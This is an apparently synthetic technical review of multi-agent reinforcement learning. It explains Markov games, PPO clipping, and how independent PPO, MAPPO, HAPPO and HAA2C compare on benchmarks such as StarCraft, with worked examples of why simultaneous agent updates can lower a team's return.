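# Heterogeneous-agent policy optimisation (HAPPO, HAA2C) and independent PPO in cooperative and mixed-motive games

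## Games, rewards and policy-gradient learning

Multi-agent reinforcement learning studies how several decision-makers, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent observes its surroundings, acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. The agents are typically robots in a warehouse, players in a simulated football match or units in a strategy game. One way to train them is to let each run a single-agent algorithm and treat the others as part of the environment. Independent PPO (IPPO) does this with proximal policy optimisation, a widely used single-agent method. Another way is to coordinate the learning, so that each agent's update takes into account the updates that others have just made. *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhong, Kuba and colleagues, 2023) describes two algorithms that do this, heterogeneous-agent PPO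 (HAPPO) and heterogeneous-agent advantage actor-critic (HAA2C). "Heterogeneous" means that the agents may differ in what they observe, what they can do and what role they play.

### Markov games

The usual model of a shared environment is the Markov game, or stochastic game. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) defines it as a set of agents, a set of states, a distribution over starting states, a transition function, and, for each agent, a set of actions and a reward function. At every step all the agents act at once, and their actions together form the joint action. The transition function gives the probability of each next state given the current state and the joint action. The game is called "Markov" because these probabilities don't depend on earlier history.

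Albrecht and colleagues illustrate the idea with a foraging task, in which robots move about a grid and collect items, some of them too heavy for one robot. To illustrate the other definitions, suppose two robots stand beside a heavy item, and at each step each robot either lifts or waits. If both lift, they collect the item, each receives a reward of 1, and the game ends. Otherwise they receive nothing and face the same choice at the next step.

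A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and the joint policy $\pi$ combines all the agents' policies. If each robot lifts with probability 0.5, independently of the other, both lift with probability 0.25. The return is the sum of rewards over time, with a reward $t$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1. When the agents share one reward, the expected return under $\pi$ is the joint return $J(\pi)$.

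The value $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$. The action value $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agents first take joint action $a$ and follow $\pi$ afterwards. The advantage is the difference between them:

$$A_\pi(s,a) = Q_\pi(s,a) - V_\pi(s)$$

In the lifting game with $\gamma = 0.9$, the robots succeed now with probability 0.25 and otherwise try again one step later, so $V = 0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.9 \times V$, which gives $V \approx 0.77$. Lifting together has an action value of 1 and so an advantage of about +0.23. Every other joint action has an action value of $0.9 \times 0.77 \approx 0.69$ and an advantage of about −0.08.

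Now suppose that robot 1 lifts while robot 2 waits. The joint advantage is −0.08, although robot 1 did exactly what the task requires. Averaging over robot 2's possible actions gives a separate advantage for each of robot 1's actions. Lifting is worth $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.69 \approx 0.85$ to robot 1, an advantage of +0.08, while waiting has an advantage of −0.08. Working out each agent's contribution to a common reward is the multi-agent credit assignment problem, and it is much harder when there are many agents and nobody knows the rules in advance.

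### Shared, opposed and mixed interests

In a shared-reward game, also called common-reward or fully cooperative, every agent receives the same reward. In a zero-sum game, the rewards add up to zero for every joint action, so with two players one's gain is the other's loss. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) uses "mixed-motive" for games with individual rewards that give agents reasons both to cooperate and to compete. The same environment can belong to different classes depending on how rewards are assigned. For example, a foraging game is shared-reward if every robot gets +1 whenever any robot collects an item. If only the robots that took part get the +1, the game is mixed-motive, because the robots still need each other to collect heavy items but compete for light ones.

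Individual rewards make credit assignment easier, and Du and colleagues note the price, which is a large number of poor equilibria. A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy from which no agent can gain by changing its policy alone. Write $U_i(\pi)$ for agent $i$'s expected return and $\pi_{-i}$ for the policies of all the others. Then $\pi$ is a Nash equilibrium if, for every agent $i$ and every alternative policy $\pi_i'$,

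$$U_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) \le U_i(\pi)$$

In the lifting game, "both always lift" is a Nash equilibrium with a return of 1. "Both always wait" is also a Nash equilibrium, with a return of 0, because a robot that lifts alone still gets nothing. So even when agents have identical interests, an equilibrium can be the worst possible outcome.

Total welfare is the sum of the agents' expected returns. In a shared-reward game with $n$ agents it equals $n$ times the joint return, so the same joint policy maximises both. With mixed motives, the best outcome for one agent can differ from the best outcome for the group, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two prisoners who both stay silent serve one year each. If both inform, they serve three years each, and if only one informs, the informer goes free while the other serves five. Informing is better for each prisoner whatever the other does, so the only Nash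 equilibrium is for both to inform. If each year served counts as a reward of −1, total welfare is −6 at this equilibrium and −2 when both stay silent.

In the Stag Hunt, two hunters get 4 each if both hunt a stag. A hunter who goes after a hare gets 3 if the other hunts the stag and 2 if not, and a lone stag hunter gets nothing. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are Nash equilibria. But learners usually begin by acting more or less at random, and against a partner who chooses at random, the stag averages 2 and the hare 2.5. Albrecht and colleagues warn that independent learners are therefore prone to end up hunting hare.

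### Policy gradients, A2C and PPO

Policy-gradient methods represent a policy as a neural network with parameters $\theta$ and adjust $\theta$ to raise the expected return. The usual estimate of the direction to move in is

$$g \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \hat A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where the sum runs over a batch of $N$ sampled steps and $\hat A_t$ is an estimate of the advantage. The gradient term points towards parameters that make the sampled action more likely, and the advantage scales the push. Actions that turned out better than the policy's average become more probable, and worse ones less.

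Advantage actor-critic (A2C) supplies the estimate with a second network. This network, the critic, learns $V$, while the policy network is the actor. As Murphy (2025) sets it out in *Reinforcement Learning*, A2C approximates the advantage from a single step:

$$\hat A_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

In the lifting game, an accurate critic gives an advantage estimate of $1 - 0.77 = 0.23$ for a successful joint lift and $0.9 \times 0.77 - 0.77 \approx -0.08$ for a failure, the same figures as before. Errors in the critic bias the estimate. Adding up real rewards over many steps reduces that bias but adds noise. Generalised advantage estimation, a common refinement, takes a weighted average of estimates over fewer and more steps.

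A2C takes one gradient step on each batch and then collects fresh data. Taking several steps would squeeze more out of each batch, but Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, report that with the plain objective this often leads to "destructively large policy updates". The advantages describe the old policy, and they become less trustworthy as the new one moves away from it. An earlier method, trust region policy optimisation, put an explicit limit on the distance between the two policies, at the cost of a more complicated optimisation. PPO gets a similar effect more cheaply. Let $\rho_t(\theta) = \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) / \pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)$ be the ratio of the new probability of the sampled action to the old one. PPO maximises

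$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\right)\right]$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the band from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ with the nearest edge of the band.

Suppose $\epsilon = 0.2$ and both robots lifted at some step, so the advantage is 0.23. Robot 1's old probability of lifting was 0.5. If an update raises it to 0.6, the ratio is 1.2 and this step contributes $1.2 \times 0.23 = 0.276$ to the objective. At 0.7 the ratio is 1.4 and the unclipped product is 0.322, but the clipped product is still 0.276, and the objective uses the smaller of the two. Raising the probability above 0.6 therefore doesn't increase this sample's contribution, and its gradient there is zero.

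Clipping does not cap the penalty for making a bad action more likely. Suppose robot 1 lifted alone at some step, with an advantage of −0.08, and the update again raises its probability of lifting to 0.7. The unclipped product is −0.112 and the clipped one is −0.096. The objective takes the minimum, −0.112, so it counts the full penalty. The ratio can still leave the band, because clipping removes only the incentive from one sample, and other samples can push the shared network weights further.

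Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot-control tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1. The average score was −0.39 without clipping or a penalty, 0.82 with clipping at $\epsilon = 0.2$, and 0.74 for the best variant that instead penalised distance from the old policy. Across 49 Atari games, PPO had the best average score over the whole of training on 30, a third method, ACER, on 18, and A2C on one. ACER did better at the end of training, leading on 28 games to PPO's 19. These experiments all used a single agent, so they support clipping as a way to reuse data safely when one policy changes but leave open what happens when several change together.

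### Learning while the others learn

That case differs because each agent's environment contains the other agents. From agent $i$'s point of view, the probability of the next state given its own action is

$$T_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} T(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i}) \prod_{j \ne i} \pi_j(a_j \mid s)$$

where $T$ is the game's fixed transition function and the product is the probability that the others take actions $a_{-i}$. Whenever another agent's policy $\pi_j$ changes, so does $T_i$. In the lifting game, the chance that robot 1's lift collects the item is simply robot 2's probability of lifting. If robot 2 drops from 0.5 to 0.1, the value of the state falls from 0.77 to about 0.34, although the rules of the game and robot 1's own policy are just as they were. A critic that had learned 0.77 is now wrong, and so is every advantage computed from it. This is non-stationarity.

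Albrecht and colleagues explain that the conditions that ensure convergence for a single learner usually do not suffice for several, and that the known proofs cover only restricted kinds of game. Murphy notes that even in games with two players and two actions, gradient ascent by both players at once need not converge, though if it does, it converges to a Nash equilibrium. Independent learning can still do well. Albrecht and colleagues compared two independent learners with one central learner that chose both robots' actions, in a foraging task on an 11-by-11 grid. They used Q-learning, which learns action values rather than a policy network. The central learner had 36 joint actions to explore in each state, while each independent learner had only 6. The independent pair learned faster, and both set-ups arrived at the optimal 13-step plan. The task was small and had fixed starting positions,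 which probably favoured the independent learners.

Centralised training with decentralised execution lies between the two. Agents often observe only part of the state, and once deployed they must act on what they observe. The critic is used only during training, so it can take global information as input, such as the full state, while each policy still uses only its own agent's observations. Such a critic is called centralised, and one that takes a single agent's observations is called local. Better information gives a better estimate of the value of the current joint policy, but an agent's partners can still change their policies during the next update.

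### Four design choices

IPPO, HAPPO, HAA2C and multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) differ in whose reward the update maximises, what the critic takes as input, whether the agents share parameters, and whether the agents update simultaneously or in sequence.

Parameter sharing means training one policy network on the experience of all the agents, so adding agents only slightly increases the resources needed for training. The plain form requires all agents to have the same observation and action spaces, and it can rule out good joint behaviour. Suppose one robot must lift the item while the other holds a door, and both observe the same state. A shared policy that lifts with probability $p$ assigns the two jobs correctly with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most 0.5, whereas two separate policies can succeed every time. Including each robot's index in the network's input removes this limit, but Zhong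 and colleagues argue that agents with different abilities and goals still interfere with each other's learning.

In simultaneous updates, all agents compute their changes against the old joint policy. In sequential updates, agents change one at a time, each optimising against the new policies of those before it. HAPPO randomises the order at each iteration and reweights the data to reflect the changes already made.

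| Algorithm | Reward maximised | Critic input | Policy networks | Update order | Clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | Each agent's own, or the shared reward if the game has only one | One agent's observations | Separate or shared | Simultaneous | Yes |
| MAPPO | Shared | Global state | One shared network by default | Simultaneous | Yes |
| HAPPO | Shared | Global state | Separate | Sequential | Yes |
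| HAA2C | Shared | Global state | Separate | Sequential | No |

The last column is there because HAPPO and HAA2C match on all four choices and differ in clipping.

Most published comparisons change several of these choices at once. HAPPO and default MAPPO differ in both parameter sharing and update order, so a gap between their scores could come from either or both. HAPPO and IPPO also differ in the critic's input and, in a mixed-motive game, possibly in the reward that each agent maximises. A cleaner test of sequential updating compares HAPPO with a MAPPO whose agents have separate networks, a variant that Zhong and colleagues also describe.

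## Independent PPO

In independent PPO, each agent updates its policy using its own data, advantage estimates and clipped objective, without accounting for what the other agents are learning. Researchers commonly use it as the baseline for coordinated methods such as HAPPO, and it is harder to beat than its simplicity suggests.

### One iteration, step by step

Each iteration starts with all the agents acting under their current policies for a fixed number of steps. At each step, each agent $i$ stores its observation $o_t^i$, its action $a_t^i$, the probability its policy gave that action, and its reward $r_t^i$. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026) uses typical settings: a separate actor and critic for each agent, 256 steps per iteration in most tasks, a discount factor of 0.99, and a clipping range $\epsilon$ of 0.2.

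Next, each agent estimates its advantages with its local critic $V_i$. It computes a one-step error for every step and then adds up the later errors with shrinking weights. This is generalised advantage estimation:

$$\delta_t^i = r_t^i + \gamma V_i(o_{t+1}^i) - V_i(o_t^i), \qquad \hat A_t^i = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}^i$$

With $\lambda = 0$, this is the one-step estimate that A2C uses. With the usual $\lambda = 0.95$ and a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, an error ten steps ahead still has a weight of about 0.54.

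In the lifting game, robot 1's advantage estimate for lifting is +0.23 or −0.08, depending on what robot 2 does. Robot 1 doesn't need to know what robot 2 did, because over a large batch the estimates average to the true advantage of +0.08. In a small batch the average can be far from that value, and adding partners increases the variation unrelated to robot 1's own choice.

Each agent then maximises PPO's clipped objective using its own advantage estimates and the ratio of its new to old action probabilities, $\rho_t^i = \pi_i(a_t^i \mid o_t^i) / \pi_{i,\text{old}}(a_t^i \mid o_t^i)$.

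The agent usually makes several passes over the batch, four in the 2026 set-up. During these passes it also trains its critic to predict the observed returns, and a small bonus for randomness keeps the policy exploring. The agents then discard the batch and play again.

All agents update at the same time, starting from the old joint policy. Suppose both robots raise their probability of lifting from 0.5 to 0.6. Each robot's ratio for lifting is 1.2, the upper limit of the clipping range, but the probability that both lift has risen from 0.25 to 0.36, a ratio of 1.44. Robot 1 computed its advantages against a partner that lifted half the time, but that partner now lifts 60% of the time. Here the two changes reinforce each other, and the state's value rises to 0.85, compared with 0.81 if only robot 1 had changed. IPPO has no mechanism to ensure that simultaneous changes reinforce each other,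 although LeRoy and Kolb (2025), in *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team*, suggest that learning among changing partners may help agents adapt to new teammates.

IPPO works with shared or separate rewards. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) defines it with local observations and local rewards, and *EU-ETS under attack?* (2026) applies it to a competitive electricity market, with separate networks for each agent. Because it allows separate rewards, IPPO is also an easy choice for social dilemmas, where giving all agents a shared reward would change the game.

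Agents can also share parameters, but they then pool their experience during training, so Su and Lu (2022), in *Decentralized Policy Optimization*, count this as centralised learning. Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, trained nine algorithms with and without sharing, giving the shared network each agent's identity as an input. Sharing raised average returns in every environment except small matrix games. The average gains were little larger than their errors, but the gains were large in tasks with rare rewards, probably because one network learned from every agent's few successes.

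### The StarCraft results of 2020

Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, tested how well agents could do without the central information that much of the field was then using in training. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), each agent controls one unit in a small battle against the game's built-in AI, and the team shares one reward. Most map names list the units, so "3m" has three marines on each side and "6h vs 8z" has six hydralisks against eight zealots. The study used 16 maps at the hardest difficulty. Its version of IPPO had local critics but shared both the actor and the critic network among the agents, and it used $\epsilon = 0.2$.

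The main baselines were independent Q-learning and QMIX, which learns action values for each agent and uses the global state to combine them into a joint value. IPPO beat QMIX on three difficult maps (corridor, 6h vs 8z and 3s5z vs 3s6z), with median win rates of 80%, 60% and 90% after 10 million steps. MAPPO's were 0%, 9% and 80%, although these figures came from an anonymous preprint. When Schroeder de Witt and colleagues gave their own agents a critic that saw the full state, the agents did substantially worse on a selection of hard maps.

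They then removed parts of IPPO on six maps to find out what it depended on. Without policy or critic clipping, it performed poorly on all six. Policy clipping was essential, while critic clipping helped on some maps, such as corridor and MMM2. Lowering the learning rate of the unclipped version did not bring it level with the clipped one, which suggests that clipping does more than slow learning down.

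Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that clipping blocks the catastrophic updates caused by partners changing. The experiment is better evidence that clipping helps than that this is the reason, because Schulman and colleagues' single-agent test, which had no partners, also collapsed without clipping. Clipping is also not essential in every task. Papoudakis and colleagues ran independent A2C, which doesn't clip, on 25 cooperative tasks. It beat IPPO on the StarCraft map 3s5z, with a return of 18.6 to 13.4, and on one of the larger foraging tasks, 0.93 to 0.67. IPPO won clearly in a simulated warehouse with four robots, 19.8 to 6.5.

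### MAPPO and the centralised critic

MAPPO differs from IPPO only in its centralised critic when both share parameters across agents, so comparing them isolates the effect of that critic as long as both get the same tuning.

Yu, Velu and colleagues (2022), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, gave them that. On 23 StarCraft maps, with six random seeds per method, the two median win rates were within four percentage points of each other on 22. The exception was 27m vs 30m, the map with the largest team, where MAPPO won 93.8% of games and IPPO 69.5%. The 2020 gap on the hard maps had disappeared:

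| Map | IPPO, 2020 study (%) | MAPPO, quoted in 2020 study (%) | IPPO, 2022 study (%) | MAPPO, 2022 study (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 100 | 99.9 | 100 | 100 |
| 3s5z vs 3s6z | 90 | 80 | 82.8 | 84.4 |
| 6h vs 8z | 60 | 9 | 84.4 | 88.3 |
| corridor | 80 | 0 | 98.4 | 100 |

Win rates under the same algorithm's name can range from 0 to 100%, so implementation matters a lot. Yu and colleagues show that one likely cause of the variation is what the "global state" contains. The state that StarCraft supplies leaves out details such as which actions an agent has available, and critics using it did worse on the harder maps. Joining all the agents' observations together made the input too large to learn from when teams were big. The best critics combined global information with the agent's own features. A centralised critic with badly chosen inputs can therefore do worse than a local one.

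Central information matters more when agents can't see something important. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a top score of 25, players see everyone's cards except their own. MAPPO's critic also saw the player's own cards. IPPO averaged slightly more with two players (24.00 to 23.89), but MAPPO led by 0.5 points with three players, about 1 with four, and 2.3 with five (23.04 to 20.75). In the simulated football tasks, each agent already observed the full state, so the two algorithms were the same.

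Papoudakis and colleagues found a similar pattern with their own code. IPPO and MAPPO scored nearly the same on most foraging tasks, but in the smaller of two warehouses, with four robots that each see only a 3-by-3 patch of floor, MAPPO's return was 49.4 and IPPO's was 31.8. Neither method is consistently better on newer benchmarks either. In *CAMAR* (2025), where agents steer through obstacles with continuous movements, MAPPO ranked first among the standard multi-agent methods and IPPO second. In *TABX* (2026), a battle simulator, both did well in most scenarios, and IPPO was ahead in three of them.

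IPPO agents can settle on a suboptimal equilibrium, and a centralised critic did not fix this. Papoudakis and colleagues tested the "climbing game", in which two agents choose among three actions for 25 rounds. The best joint action pays 11 per round, but if one agent chooses its part of it and the other picks wrongly, both can lose 30. IPPO and MAPPO each ended with a return of 175, or 7 per round, when 275 was possible. The joint action worth 7 is a Nash equilibrium, though not the best one. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues saw the same failure with IPPO in a version of the Stag Hunt with a penalty for hunting alone. They argued that it rarely occurs in StarCraft, perhaps because a battle breaks one hard act of coordination into a sequence of easier ones.

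Sun, Devlin and colleagues (2023), in *Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity*, compared the two algorithms on four more maps, with 8 to 24 agents, and found that they performed similarly. Their explanation is that once both critics have converged, a local critic's value equals the centralised value averaged over everything the agent can't see, so the two methods have the same expected advantages. In practice, though, policies keep changing during training, and the information available to a critic may affect how quickly and steadily it adapts, as it seems to in five-player Hanabi.

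### Why clipping may help when partners change

The critic seems to make little difference. Sun and colleagues argue that simultaneous PPO works because clipping each agent's probability ratio also limits how far the team's joint policy moves.

Their starting point is the single-agent theory behind trust region methods. Total variation distance measures how much two policies differ: it is half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities, so a robot that goes from lifting with probability 0.5 to 0.6 has moved 0.1. Let $\alpha$ be the largest such distance over all states and $\xi$ the size of the largest advantage. Then

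$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) \ge L(\pi_{\text{new}}) - \frac{4\xi\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha^2$$

where $L$ is the return that the old data predict for the new policy. The predicted gain grows in proportion to $\alpha$ and the penalty in proportion to $\alpha^2$. A small enough step in a good direction must therefore help.

For a team, the same argument holds if one treats the joint policy as a single policy and clips the joint ratio, which is the product of all the agents' ratios. IPPO and MAPPO instead clip each agent's ratio separately, so the joint ratio can go far outside the band. With 27 agents each at a ratio of 1.1, it is about 13. The old proof also assumes fixed transition probabilities, but from one agent's point of view these shift whenever its partners update.

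Sun and colleagues deal with the shift by counting everyone's changes. They redefine $\alpha$ as the sum of all $n$ agents' average distances, and show that the return as seen by any agent $k$ satisfies

$$J_k(\pi_{\text{new}}) - J_k(\pi_{\text{old}}) \ge \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{n} U_j - \frac{2n\gamma\xi\alpha}{1-\gamma}\right]$$

where $U_j$ is the predicted gain from agent $j$'s change. If every ratio stays between $1/(1+\epsilon)$ and $1+\epsilon$, each agent moves by at most $\epsilon$ on average, so $\alpha \le n\epsilon$. With more agents the bound gets looser, and keeping the team's total movement fixed requires a smaller clipping range. A total of 0.5 allows $\epsilon = 0.1$ for five agents but less than 0.02 for 27.

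The formula limits how much one update can reduce performance, but it does not guarantee monotonic improvement, although Sun and colleagues say it does. No advantage is larger than $\xi$, so the predicted gains add up to at most $2\xi\alpha$. The penalty is $n\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times that maximum, or 495 times for five agents and $\gamma = 0.99$. Both quantities shrink in proportion to $\alpha$, so smaller steps don't change the balance as they do for a single agent, and the right-hand side never exceeds zero. The result still gives a reason to tighten clipping as teams grow.

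The experiments test that second idea, again on StarCraft. On a five-agent map, clipping kept the ratios small only when the number of passes over the data was also suitable. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ some ratios exceeded 1.2, and with 0.3 some reached 1.6. After the first round of updates, the agents' average distance from their old policies stayed below 0.2 with $\epsilon = 0.1$, and was spread almost evenly between 0 and 0.8 without clipping. The distance summed over the team grew nearly in proportion to the number of agents, which is close to what summing alone would produce.

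On the four maps where Sun and colleagues plotted returns, a clipping range of $\epsilon = 0.1$ gave steady improvement and the best results. With 0.5 or 1.0 the agents stalled early, especially on the maps with 10 and 27 agents. For teams that size they recommend values such as 0.08, 0.05 or 0.03. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, teams of five and eight agents changed their policies too little per update to learn well. On the same two large maps, they also tried clipping the joint ratio, which did better than clipping each agent's ratio separately at the same $\epsilon$. However, joint clipping needs advantages for joint actions, which may be hard to estimate for large teams.

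Yu and colleagues reached similar advice through experiments with MAPPO. Clipping ranges of 0.2 and above often produced worse policies, while 0.05 learned more slowly on several maps but finished high and with less variation. Fifteen passes over each batch consistently produced worse StarCraft policies than five or ten, whereas tens of passes are common in single-agent control tasks. Yu and colleagues hypothesise that the difference arises because each agent's partners change their policies during training. These results fit that explanation better than the 2020 ablation did, because here the team setting needed tighter limits than the single-agent one. But bigger StarCraft maps are also harder in other ways, so the effect of team size alone is uncertain.

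### Convergence results

Su and Lu observed in 2022 that IPPO still had no convergence guarantee, and traced the problem to its objective. Agent $i$ uses an advantage averaged over its partners' old policies, but the joint return after the update depends on their new policies, and IPPO does not control the difference.

Their alternative, Decentralized Policy Optimization (DPO), adds penalties large enough to cover that difference. Let $D_i$ be the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the distance between policies, between agent $i$'s old and new policies in any state. Each agent maximises

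$$\frac{1}{n} L_i(\pi_i) - M\sqrt{D_i} - C D_i, \qquad M = \frac{2\xi}{1-\gamma}, \quad C = \frac{4\gamma\xi}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $L_i$ is the gain that agent $i$'s own advantages predict. Su and Lu prove that the sum of these objectives over all the agents is a lower bound on the change in the joint return. Every agent can therefore maximise its own part without communicating, and the joint return cannot fall.

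The constants rule out any step, whereas Su and Lu say that they are large and would make the steps small. The gain $L_i$ is never more than $M\sqrt{D_i}$, so after division by $n$ it can't outweigh the first penalty. The best choice for each agent is therefore to keep its old policy, and the joint return never falls because no policy changes.

The version that Su and Lu ran replaces $M$ and $C$ with two adjustable weights and uses the average divergence instead of the largest. An agent doubles both weights when its average divergence exceeds 1.5 times a target, and halves them when it falls below the target divided by 1.5. Su and Lu acknowledge that this version may lose the guarantee, so it is best to judge it as a theory-inspired alternative to clipping.

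Su and Lu compared DPO with IPPO using five seeds and no parameter sharing, and DPO did better on three navigation tasks, five simulated-robot tasks and five StarCraft maps. It also did better in a randomly generated game with 100 states and six agents, small enough to calculate the best possible return, though it remained well short of that optimum. The comparison favoured DPO or weakened IPPO in two ways. Su and Lu chose DPO's target divergence separately for each group of tasks, and they did not let agents share parameters. Without sharing, neither method could win on 27m vs 30m or MMM2, so they compared rewards there, whereas Yu and colleagues' IPPO, with sharing, won 69.5% and 86.7% of its games on those maps. *Fully Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, describes TVPO, a follow-up by Su and Lu built around total variation distance.

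Theory for PPO has advanced since, but only for a single agent. Döring, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO*, treat repeated passes over a batch as approximate gradient ascent, control the accumulated error, and prove a convergence theorem. They still describe PPO's theoretical foundations as incomplete. Su, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping*, go further by analysing the clipped actor and the learned critic together. With $T$ updates and suitable step sizes, their bounds on the policy's gradient and on the critic's error shrink in proportion to $T^{-2/5}$. They assume that the critic can represent the true values, that every relevant action keeps some minimum probability, and that the policy stays close to the one that collected the data. They state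 that the result does not cover unrestricted PPO with neural networks.

Neither theorem carries over to IPPO, because both concern an agent in an environment with fixed rules, and an IPPO agent's environment includes partners that are learning. The closest multi-agent results concern other algorithms. For example, *Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games* (Sun, Liu et al., 2023) proves that an unclipped independent method reaches an approximate Nash equilibrium in a class of games that includes shared-reward ones. The proof assumes exact values in place of a learned critic, and its guarantee would still allow the method to settle on the equilibrium with a reward of 7 in the climbing game. According to *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates* (2026), it was still an open question in June 2026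 whether trust-region methods with independent actors can reach the best joint policy.

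## How simultaneous updates can lower the joint return

In the lifting game, two robots that raised their probability of lifting at the same time helped each other. In other games, two changes that would each help on their own do damage when the agents make them together. Zhong and colleagues show this with a game that has two agents, one state and two actions, numbered 0 and 1. The agents receive a shared reward:

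| | Agent 2 plays 0 | Agent 2 plays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Agent 1 plays 1 | 2 | −1 |

Suppose two robots meet at a narrow doorway, and each chooses 0 (wait) or 1 (go). The team earns 2 if one goes while the other waits. If both wait, nothing happens, and if both go, they collide.

### Best responses at the same time and in turn

Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the probabilities that agents 1 and 2 go. With only one state, the agents can ignore the future, so the joint return is the expected reward:

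$$J = 2q_1(1-q_2) + 2(1-q_1)q_2 - q_1q_2 = 2q_1 + 2q_2 - 5q_1q_2$$

Suppose both agents start by going with probability 0.3, for a return of 0.75. Against a partner that goes 30% of the time, going is worth $2 - 3 \times 0.3 = 1.1$ and waiting is worth $2 \times 0.3 = 0.6$, so each agent's best response (the policy that earns most against the partner's current one) is to go every time. Either agent switching alone would raise the return to 1.1, but if both switch at once, they always collide and the return falls to −1, the worst possible.

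Going beats waiting whenever the partner goes less than 40% of the time. Zhong and colleagues prove that if this holds for both agents at the start, simultaneous best responses lead to a joint return of −1. The return at such a start is never below 0, so the team always loses at least 1. At the next update each agent faces a partner that always goes, so both switch to waiting and earn 0. They then switch back to going, and the cycle repeats.

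If the agents instead respond in turn, agent 1 switches to always going, which raises the return to 1.1 as expected. Agent 2 then waits, because waiting is now worth 2 and going is worth −1. This raises the return to 2, the best possible. HAPPO's sequential updates are based on the same idea.

This endless switching is common in two-player games. Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb (2025), in *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games*, studied potential games, in which a single function of the joint action captures every player's incentives. Shared-reward games are the simplest case. They drew the function's values at random and proved that, with two players and enough actions, simultaneous best responses almost always end in a cycle of two joint actions. The players reach such a cycle within about ten steps with probability at least 95%. The doorway cycle has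 the same structure. The agents alternate between (1,1) and (0,0) and miss the two Nash equilibria, (0,1) and (1,0), which they would reach if only one of them switched.

With three or more players, however, the simulations mostly converged to a Nash equilibrium, and more often as the number of actions grew. Simultaneous best responses also reached equilibrium much faster than a gradient-based method, although the gradient method's equilibria tended to have moderately higher payoffs. So simultaneous updating doesn't always fail, even with the largest possible steps.

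### How the size of the step matters

If the agents change their probabilities of going by $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$, the return changes by

$$\Delta J = (2-5q_2)\,\Delta_1 + (2-5q_1)\,\Delta_2 - 5\,\Delta_1\Delta_2$$

The first two terms are the gains the agents expect, each assuming that its partner does not change. The last term is the effect of both changing at once, which neither agent takes into account. If both agents raise their probability from 0.3 by $d$, the return changes by $d - 5d^2$, so it rises when $d$ is below 0.2 and falls when $d$ is larger. Full best responses raise both probabilities by 0.7, which changes the return by $0.7 - 2.45 = -1.75$.

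The same calculation gives a rough idea of what happens in larger teams. Suppose each of $n$ agents expects a gain of $gd$ from a step of size $d$, and each pair of agents loses $hd^2$ by moving together. There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so the team gains only if

$$d < \frac{2g}{(n-1)h}$$

The safe step size is roughly inversely proportional to the number of agents, which is consistent with Sun and colleagues' advice to tighten clipping as teams grow. The estimate is pessimistic because it assumes that every pair of agents clashes, and it leaves out interactions among three or more agents.

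A second example, with continuous actions, shows that limiting each agent's step doesn't help if the limit is too loose. It comes from *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021), which introduced HAPPO. The reward is the product of the two actions, $r = a_1a_2$, and each agent draws its action from a normal distribution with a learnable mean and a variance of 1. The means start at −0.25 and 0.25, so the expected reward is their product, −0.0625. Agent 1 gains by raising its mean because agent 2's is positive, and agent 2 gains by lowering its mean because agent 1's is negative.

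If both agents move by $d$, the return becomes $-(0.25-d)^2$. A step of 0.25 raises it to 0. A step of 0.5 makes the agents swap places and brings the return back to its starting value of −0.0625, and any larger step lowers it further. Kuba and colleagues cap each agent's Kullback–Leibler divergence at 0.5. For these distributions the divergence is $d^2/2$, so each agent can move its mean by up to 1. If both move that far, the means become 0.75 and −0.75 and the return falls to −0.5625. A cap of 0.125 would have prevented the fall by limiting each agent's step to 0.5.

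Updating the agents in turn raises the return even with the loose cap. Agent 1 moves its mean to 0.75, which raises the return to 0.1875. Because agent 1's mean is now positive, agent 2 raises its own mean to 1.25 instead of lowering it, and the return reaches 0.9375.

### Small steps and identical agents

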